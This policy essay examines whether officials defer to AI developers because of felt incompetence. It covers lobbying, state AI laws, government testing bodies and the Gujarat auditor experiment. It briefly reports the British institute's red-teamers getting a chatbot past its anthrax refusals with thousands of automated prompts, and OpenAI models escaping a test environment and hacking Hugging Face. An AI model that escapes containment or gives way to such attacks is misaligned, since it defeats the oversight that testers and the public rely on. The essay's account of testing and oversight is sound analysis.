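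Much of Mittelsteadt's evidence concerns appointments. Of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee, 22 were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Congress also set up a task force to plan a shared computing resource for researchers, and required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report explained in detail how to run the resource, but gave only two paragraphs to the problem the resource was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt thinks economists would have first asked whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI. He thinks it mostly does not. Wei and colleagues, however, report that academic researchers often depend on companies for computing power.

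He also quotes legislators who wanted to hand decisions to others. Representative Ted Lieu, who was drafting a bill for a new AI agency, said that legislators "lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines". The sponsor of a New Jersey bill to create an artificial intelligence officer thought it unwise for a state legislator to "overprescribe" policy and wanted people with deep experience to work it out.

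These legislators said publicly that they believed legislators knew too little, and gave that as their reason for delegating. So officials who feel incompetent may rely on experts even when they admit the feeling openly. If this is what usually happens, private briefings and anonymous questions will make little difference, because officials have no ignorance to hide. It matters a great deal who the experts are. An agency staffed by independent scientists could challenge a developer better than Lieu could, but one staffed by the developer's former employees might not.

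Mittelsteadt's cases do not separate expertise from money as cleanly as his argument requires, because his technologists include company executives. He also counts who sits on committees, which does not show whether officials test the advice they get, and he concedes that the influence of outside technologists cannot be measured. For example, nine days after Altman's testimony, Pennsylvania legislators introduced a bill to study the licensing proposal, which Mittelsteadt takes as a sign of Altman's sway. But Marcus, who did not work for OpenAI, had told the same hearing that developers should have to make a safety case to get a licence, and a study is a fairly reasonable way to check a proposal.

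### Agencies that buy AI

Officials who buy AI deal with companies about particular products, so they have more occasions to ask questions than legislators do. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people at three American public agencies, including directors, in-house developers and frontline staff. The vendors described in the study sell specialised tools, such as software that rates the condition of roads, and do not necessarily develop general-purpose AI.

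One city had bought a tool of that sort, and a council member noticed that its scores favoured repairs in some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. City staff asked the vendor for an explanation, but the vendor refused because the information was proprietary. The city went without an answer because its contract did not entitle it to one, not because anyone was too embarrassed to ask.

The city's officials doubted that a stricter contract would solve this, since a vendor could refuse to sign and sell to a less demanding customer. They also said that companies sometimes add AI features to existing software without telling the city, so staff may not know to ask about them. Weak bargaining power and missing information explain these cases well, and encouraging officials to speak up would not have changed the outcome.

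The study contains some evidence of silence, but it comes from inside the agencies. A frontline worker who had taken part in a trial of an AI tool said that colleagues ran it without really evaluating it. The worker suggested that they might have been afraid of insulting the developers, short of time, or unsure what feedback the developers wanted. An agency leader had often seen people with no technical background sit through a meeting and "just not have any idea of what the conversation is".

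These two accounts are the closest the AI record comes to the concealment that the hypothesis describes, but both are second-hand, and neither speaker said that shame had kept anyone quiet. The developers in the trial were colleagues, not a company with something to sell. The agency leader was talking about how to include members of the public, not about officials who had a decision to make.

When frontline workers did raise concerns, managers and developers tended to attribute them to a poor understanding of AI. But the workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had more practical objections, for instance that the tool depended on data they would have to enter consistently on top of their existing work. People who expect others to treat their objections as ignorance may stop raising them, even if they understand the matter well.

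Officials who were uneasy about AI did not always accept it. At one agency, a director stopped a tool for assessing reports of child maltreatment because she thought it would not have helped her own family when child services dealt with them. The manager whose team built the tool believed that she was wrong and that it would have rated the family as very low risk, but the developers could not change her mind.

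### What companies spend

AI developers have lobbied officials rather than relying on them being too timid to ask questions. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023. Industry hired 85% of those working in 2023. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in previous years.

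OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and Anthropic alone spent more than the chip maker Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Meta spent the most of the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These totals include lobbying on subjects other than AI, especially at Google, Microsoft and Meta.

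Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations by AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million ahead of the November 2026 elections. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. This total is about thirty times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026, although it also includes donations from investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

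AI companies seem to be spending more on politics because officials have become less compliant. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and by Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Donors would have little reason to campaign against lawmakers who were too embarrassed to challenge the industry. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a third-quarter jump in lobbying to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

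The spending is also a strong alternative explanation for any future deference. A legislator who has watched a super PAC defeat a colleague may drop her bill even if she understands every technical argument against it.

### Laws and bills that restrict developers

Three large states have passed laws that bind AI developers. California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

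State legislators generally have fewer staff than members of Congress and no better grasp of AI, yet they acted first. This counts against the idea that officials who lack expertise leave developers alone. It also fits the surveys of local officials, who as a group felt ill-informed about AI but favoured regulating it.

Legislators may still defer to developers in a subtler way, by passing a law that requires each company to publish a safety framework, which sets out how it will identify and control dangers from its own AI models. Such a law leaves much of the technical content to the companies, and the state then has to judge whether it is any good. Legislators might choose this kind of law because they doubt their own expertise. But it is also a sensible choice when a technology changes faster than a legislature can amend its statutes, so their motive can't be inferred from the form of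 the law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have "precursor" traits listed in the bill. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). The bill has not become law.

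A ban may appeal to legislators who cannot tell a good safety test from a bad one, because they would not have to trust a company's tests. If the anonymous senator who spoke to Axios is right, unfamiliarity turns some legislators against AI. There is no evidence that it did so with Sanders or Casar, and people who understand the technology very well also favour a ban. The bill would not remove the need for expertise, since somebody would have to decide which systems have the precursor traits. But it shows that legislators worried about AI have options other than accepting what a developer tells them.

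Distrust has a similar effect. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that large companies may support regulation to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. A legislator who thinks like this will hesitate to act on a developer's warning that AI is dangerous. But a company can have selfish reasons for reporting a real risk as well as for exaggerating one, so she would need to examine the evidence even if she is right about the motive.

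### Congress and the White House in September 2026

*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that by autumn 2026 lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but unlikely to do so quickly. The events of 29 September supported this assessment. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a lunch that day at which President Trump, members of his cabinet and House Speaker Mike Johnson met the heads of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Afterwards Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation, and praised the industry's own statement of principles, with its "robust internal controls". When a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied that they were "outstanding people".

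The White House then released a commitment that Trump and the executives had signed. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and said that turning the agreed steps into law might make sense "over time". No other case in the AI record comes much closer to open deference. Trump said his reason was his high opinion of the executives. If he meant it, his motive was admiration, and nothing suggests that he was hiding confusion. He had also favoured a hands-off approach before the meeting, so the executives may not have needed to persuade him.

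On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would have required developers to let the board examine each new AI model at least 45 days before releasing it. Warner sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork of state laws", and that Congress should not legislate hastily. He was working on a different bill about catastrophic risks with one Republican and one Democratic colleague.

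Cruz's objections concerned who should hold power and had little to do with engineering, so they don't show how well he followed the technical arguments. Senator Thom Tillis came closer to deference when he suggested convening the industry to work out what "self-imposed regs" it could operate under. But he also mentioned certification, and his suggestion may have been the start of a negotiation.

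Other senators showed no deference. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves when they could maximise their share value instead. His question was about incentives, so he could ask it without knowing how an AI model works. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing before release. Disagreement within the president's party makes it harder to attribute the Senate's inaction to a general feeling of incompetence.

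Felt incompetence could still have contributed to the delay. A senator who is unsure whether 45 days is long enough to test an AI model may prefer to wait for another bill, and "we must not rush" is a respectable way to avoid admitting uncertainty. Without a federal rule, developers can carry on as before, even if the senator neither trusts them nor believes their claims. Hiding confusion could therefore favour developers, as the fourth premise of the embarrassment hypothesis states, without anyone in Congress deferring to them. But waiting is equally useful to a senator who opposes regulation, fears a super PAC or is negotiating a rival bill, and the public record of that day does not show that any senator waited because of embarrassment.

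## Technical staff inside government

A senator who cannot tell whether 45 days is long enough to test an AI model could ask someone who has tested one, if such a person worked in the same building. An embedded expert, meaning someone with technical training who works inside a government body, could reduce the senator's deference to developers in three ways.

A technical expert on staff may know how long a test takes, which narrows the expertise gap between a senator and a developer. The senator can also ask her in private what a "parameter" is, instead of at a public hearing. If she questions the developer herself, the senator doesn't need to follow the argument.

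Technical staff can let officials ask questions in private, give them technical knowledge, and cross-examine companies. Only the first addresses officials' embarrassment about what they don't know. Knowledge would help a confident official just as much, and an expert can cross-examine a company whether the official is embarrassed or just busy.

Officials may hesitate to ask questions even in private. Shame kept the Karnataka villagers from asking even friends for help, and a minister may feel the same about an adviser in her own office. She may also worry that the adviser will later work for a company and remember what she did not know. But answering questions is the adviser's job, and nobody expects a minister to have an adviser's technical knowledge, so she has less reason to bluff than the regulators in Hakenes and Schnabel's model.

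### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the science ministry, is one of the largest government bodies of this kind. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute itself says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

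The institute's researchers test AI models, often before release. The New York Times watched four of them try to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused direct requests but complied after an algorithm sent it thousands of prompts. The researchers also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and they have found major gaps in every leading model they have examined. They report the problems to the developer, which tries to fix them. Testing lets them question a developer thoroughly, because they don't have to take its word for anything they can try themselves.

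The AI Security Institute's recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, lists salaries mostly between £65,000 and £145,000. The top level combines a base salary of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395. Nearly half of that pay therefore depends on the government's willingness to treat these specialists differently from other civil servants. Many of them still gave up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

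Ministers do not work alongside the AI Security Institute's researchers, so the institute supplies knowledge and tests models more than it answers ministers' private questions. Jade Leung was a partial exception. She advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI while serving as the institute's chief technology officer, and a prime minister can ask his own adviser very basic questions. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

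### The American centre

The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. That would pay about 50 people at the British institute's top salary, with nothing left for computing. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing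 its reports on the safety of AI models, and in August members of Congress started asking why.

A House committee voted unanimously in June to put the centre into law with $20 million a year (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed two amendments, one to provide $100 million and one to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figures.

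The centre gets some of its expertise from Scale AI, a company that builds testing tools for governments and businesses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test that Scale developed under a research agreement with the centre. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject, and Scale's head of policy said that the government must interpret the results and make the decisions. The judgement stays with the government only if somebody there can tell whether the questions are good.

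### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has far stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, request access to the most advanced models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The unit using these powers had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, puts the office's safety unit at about 40 people in the autumn and notes that it was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement.

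The office quickly began using its powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Fellows in Congress

Several private programmes in the United States place experts closer to elected officials. According to Transformer, TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, instead trains mid-career staff who already work there.

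Samuel Hammond, who directs the foundation's AI policy work, says congressional aides come to him with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI." The boss could admit to a fellow in that office that she did not know what she wanted. But the fellow has no more power over a company than the office does, and cannot test a model that the company does not share.

The table compares how each arrangement might reduce deference.

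| Arrangement | Supplies knowledge | Gives officials someone to ask in private | Questions developers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Yes, mainly through its tests | Only for officials with an adviser from the institute | Yes, if the company cooperates |
| CAISSI (United States) | Yes, but it no longer publishes its reports | Possibly, for the White House | Yes, if the company cooperates |
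| AI Office (European Union) | Yes, with a small staff | Not its purpose | Yes, with legal powers |
| Fellow in a member's office | Yes, within the fellow's own field | Yes | Only in meetings and hearings |

If embarrassment is an important cause of officials' deference, fellowships should help more than their size suggests, and a large institute across the city from them should help less than its size suggests.

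### Effects on decisions

Most of the evidence is about developers' behaviour, and little of it is about officials. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, so its staff can check some of what companies say. This does not show whether ministers defer less as a result.

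The institute's work on Mythos comes closest to an example. Anthropic announced this model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. This gave British ministers a source other than Anthropic on the model's dangers, but nobody has shown that the findings changed any of their decisions.

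No one appears to have evaluated whether congressional fellows, the American centre or the AI Office have led officials to test more of what developers tell them. Simply comparing offices that have a technologist with offices that don't would mislead, because an office that seeks one out probably already questions companies more than most. If a fellowship had more willing offices than fellows, it could assign the fellows by lottery, and researchers could then count how many company claims each office checked in the following year.

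### Who pays the experts

Some critics object that the fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. A fellow paid by an interested party may soften her advice without anyone asking her to. Even a scrupulously honest fellow may serve the funder's purposes. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, a privately paid fellow is a subsidy, so a funder can make sympathetic members more effective by placing fellows with them, whatever the fellows believe.

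Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. He also asks why Congress relies on the private sector for skilled staff when it can hire them itself. His defence of the fellowships is reasonable when an office would otherwise have no expert, but it is weaker if free fellows make Congress less inclined to pay for its own experts.

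Public bodies also accept help from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is about three times the AI Security Institute's annual budget. If the laboratory studies how AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, its staff will be assessing companies that support the laboratory.

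Some companies want the government to have strong technical experts. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer that relied on officials' ignorance would have little reason to do that, although it might do so because it prefers one federal tester to fifty state regulators.

### Where experts come from and where they go

Several of the British institute's leaders used to work for companies whose models it tests. Leung led OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion.

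An engineer who joins government from an AI developer can sell her shares, but she will keep her friendships and habits of thought. She might have the kind of loyalty that the Dutch studies found among former bankers. But she would also know which questions her old employer would rather not answer, and a government that refused to hire people like her would have few other candidates.

The hope of a future industry job could make government experts either stricter or more lenient toward companies. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which gives regulators a reason to become competent and exacting. It also cites evidence that commissioners who later joined the industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. The same regulator could easily do both, being strict for several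 years to build a reputation and then lenient in the last year.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a former official may not work for the companies she oversaw. As von Knebel notes, this may put off talented applicants by narrowing their future careers, and that drawback is unusually serious in AI. Some of the British institute's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Someone who could earn $2 million a year at a developer would lose more from a one-year ban than they would earn in ten years at the institute's top rate.

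Experts may also depend on politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while supporters expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The move could also give the president's advisers experts to consult privately, but experts who can lose their posts for an unwelcome answer are not much use as a check on companies the president admires.

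### Experts who advise against strict rules

One congressional staffer said that technical expertise makes the strictest rules less likely. The staffer could be describing capture, since people who learn about AI from developers may come to reason like them, much as Cohn came to reason like the nuclear analysts.

It could equally describe better judgement. Suppose a bill bans the release of any model whose safeguards a tester can get past. A legislator who has never met a tester might think this a modest requirement. An expert would tell her that the British institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so the bill would probably ban them all. She can then keep the wording if she wants a ban, or ask for different wording if she only wanted safer models, and either way the law ends up closer to what she intended.

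Distinguishing these possibilities requires more than counting the strict rules an office drops after hiring an expert. It helps to check whether she also objects to weak rules, and whether she accepts arguments that hurt developers as readily as those that help them. An adviser who calls every proposed test premature but never finds a company's own test inadequate has probably adopted the company's view.

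Expertise can also lead officials to favor stricter rules. The institute's researchers found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. A legislator who hears this from her own adviser may well want more regulation.

### Deferring to the adviser instead

An official who accepts her adviser's judgement untested, instead of the company's, is still deferring. Senator Pressler may have deferred in this way to Carter's paper on missile defence. Deferring to an adviser is better than deferring to the company if the adviser has no stake in the answer, but nobody will catch the adviser's mistakes.

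A second adviser helps more if the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each overlooks 30% of the false claims that companies make. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will overlook only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they trained in the same laboratory and have the same blind spots, the figure could be close to 30%. An economist or a former hospital manager will miss things that a computer scientist would notice, but will probably notice some of what the computer scientist misses.

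Officials also find it easier to ask questions when their advisers disagree. Asking why two experts differ reveals little about an official's own ability, because the disagreement shows that the point is hard. A group that is mixed only in name is not enough, however. Only four of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". According to von Knebel, the group's final guidelines left out proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

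### Access that depends on goodwill

Technical staff at the British institute rely on developers' goodwill for models to test, because the institute has no legal power to demand them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House reversed its request after 17 days.

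Voluntary access gives even confident experts a reason to defer. A researcher who suspects that a harsh report will lose her access to the next model has the same motive for tact as the New York Fed examiners who needed bankers' cooperation. The institute has regularly found serious faults, which suggests that it has not been especially timid, and the September interruption began with a government, not with a company punishing criticism. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot judge how blunt it is. Its researchers also receive no information about how developers train their leading models.

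*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government proposed a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The government might still struggle to use that power on an American company if the White House objected.

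European experience suggests that legal powers are not enough on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was unclear whether the EU's AI Office could act, because the bloc's AI law generally exempts testing before a model's release. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

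### Designing the posts

Public funding most directly addresses worries about who pays for technical staff, and it has to cover computing and equipment as well as salaries. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern equivalent of Congress's former assessment office would cost close to $100 million a year. This is a tiny share of the federal budget, but Kosar notes that voters often think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more. Special allowances like Britain's can narrow the pay gap without raising every civil servant's salary, though they won't match developers' offers.

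A cooling-off period would deter fewer applicants if the government kept paying former staff during it, or if it covered only companies whose models they had personally assessed. Agencies could also take staff off these assessments once they start looking for another job, since the evidence of favouritism comes from officials' last year in office. Some posts should be permanent, because fellows take their knowledge with them when they leave, and Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise may increase dependence over time if the agency learns nothing from it.

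Openness would help reveal deference to both companies and advisers. Peru's communications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they receive on a proposed rule and their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. An AI agency could do the same with developers' factual claims and state whether and how its staff tested each one. The agency would find it hard to justify a long list of claims marked "accepted, not tested", and the table would give researchers their first direct measure of deference.

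A public record of staff checks could make embarrassment worse if it also exposed officials' questions. An official will ask her adviser what a word means only if she trusts the adviser to keep the question private. The agency should therefore publish what its staff checked but not who needed an explanation. The adviser should also have no say over the official's promotion, and should remain bound by confidentiality after leaving for a company.

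## Independent assessors

An official who doesn't understand a developer's claim, and won't admit this even to her own adviser, can still have an independent assessor check it. The assessor, who is part of neither the company nor her office, tests the system or examines the company's evidence and reports a finding. In terms of Hakenes and Schnabel's model, the assessor would read the colour of the ball for her. She can then cite the finding to refuse an exemption, without having to follow the engineering or tell the company that she can't.

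An independent assessor helps only under certain conditions. Suppose a developer says that its model will not help anyone make a pathogen. The assessor needs access to the model, preferably including a version without safeguards, to test what information it can provide. The assessor also needs enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer, and should lose nothing by reporting one. The report has to state the result in terms the official can use, because a confusing report would be one more thing she pretends to understand. If any of these conditions is not met, the assessor may do harm, since a report that finds no problems makes the developer's claim look tested.

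### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes assessors honest comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, western India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

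Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, although the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the readings.

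The study covered all 473 plants subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
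- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

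Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new system narrowed this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

Under the old system, the colleges found about 56% of readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 85%. An official who trusted a reported pass would therefore have been right at most 66% of the time (56/85), compared with 56% for one who ignored the audits and assumed that every reading complied. Under the new system, the colleges found about 62% within the limit and auditors reported about 67%, so a reported pass could be correct up to 92% of the time.

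Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group raise this estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the worst polluters, which also faced the most severe action from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of its actions over readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those over readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

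### Which change made auditors honest

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each change separately, but some of their results narrow the possible explanations. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new one. Honest firms joining the new system cannot explain this difference. Extra income cannot explain it either, because a firm could have spent that money on better work at all the plants it audited.

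Accuracy bonuses probably helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump elsewhere. But everyone under the new system got the bonuses at the same time, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Backchecks may also have helped, since auditors who had recently had one became more accurate at plants still under the old system.

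The researchers think the changes depended on each other. Auditors could have taken higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it. Even with checks, they would have wanted a reputation for leniency if plants still chose whom to hire. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment cannot confirm it, and a government that copied only the central fund should not expect the same results.

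The experiment is much less informative about embarrassment. The regulator already knew that the reports were worthless and gave them little more than a formal review. It lacked accurate readings, not the confidence to question the reports. A pollution report is also easy to use, because an official only has to compare a number with a limit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Gujarat's old auditors depended on the company for their next contract. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its aircraft certification work to manufacturers' employees, who are supposed to represent the agency while they do it. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, new flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

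JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation" among the main factors that a congressional inquiry identified. Democratic staff wrote the inquiry's report, which may have affected its emphasis.

The evidence most clearly supports withheld information as a cause. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the full report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. Safety guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA this result, and employees who were supposed to represent the agency knew about it but did not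 pass it on. A bolder FAA official might have asked whether anyone had timed a pilot, but would have had no sign of a problem to prompt the question.

Pressure also played a part, because Boeing was competing with Airbus and wanted the aircraft certified quickly, and the employees who represented the FAA had careers at Boeing to think about. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request. Those experts understood enough to object, so more training for them would have achieved little.

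How much a lack of expertise contributed is harder to judge. An agency that could do all its certification itself would have less need to delegate, and the committee's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), condemns "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". But it also blames "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers", who did not lack expertise. The inquiry did not apportion the blame, and its main findings do not include officials approving something because they were ashamed of not understanding it. The case supports putting assessors outside the company more than it supports the embarrassment hypothesis.

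### Who chooses and pays AI assessors

AI developers already submit some models to outside testers, and governments have begun to require such testing. The table compares the main arrangements, excluding testing by government staff, with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, on visits arranged in advance |
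| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, by lottery | A central fund | The same, with unannounced backchecks by others |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Whatever the audit reasonably requires, under the developer's security rules |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Usually the developer, in all likelihood | The model's internal workings and a version with few safeguards |
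| Voluntary evaluations | The developer, by agreement with the evaluator | Philanthropists and developers | Usually only the model's answers |

Nobody has introduced the Gujarat reform for AI. In every AI arrangement in the table, the company has a large say in who examines it.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois passed the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year.

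The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still be lenient to get next year's contract, which is the conflict that corrupted the Gujarat audits. The Act's audit provisions do not assign auditors by lottery, pay them from a central fund or require backchecks. They also do not limit how often a developer may rehire the same auditor, although even Gujarat's old rules had such a limit.

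The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, along with other material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are sensible for valuable secrets, but they will make the auditor's work harder to check afterwards.

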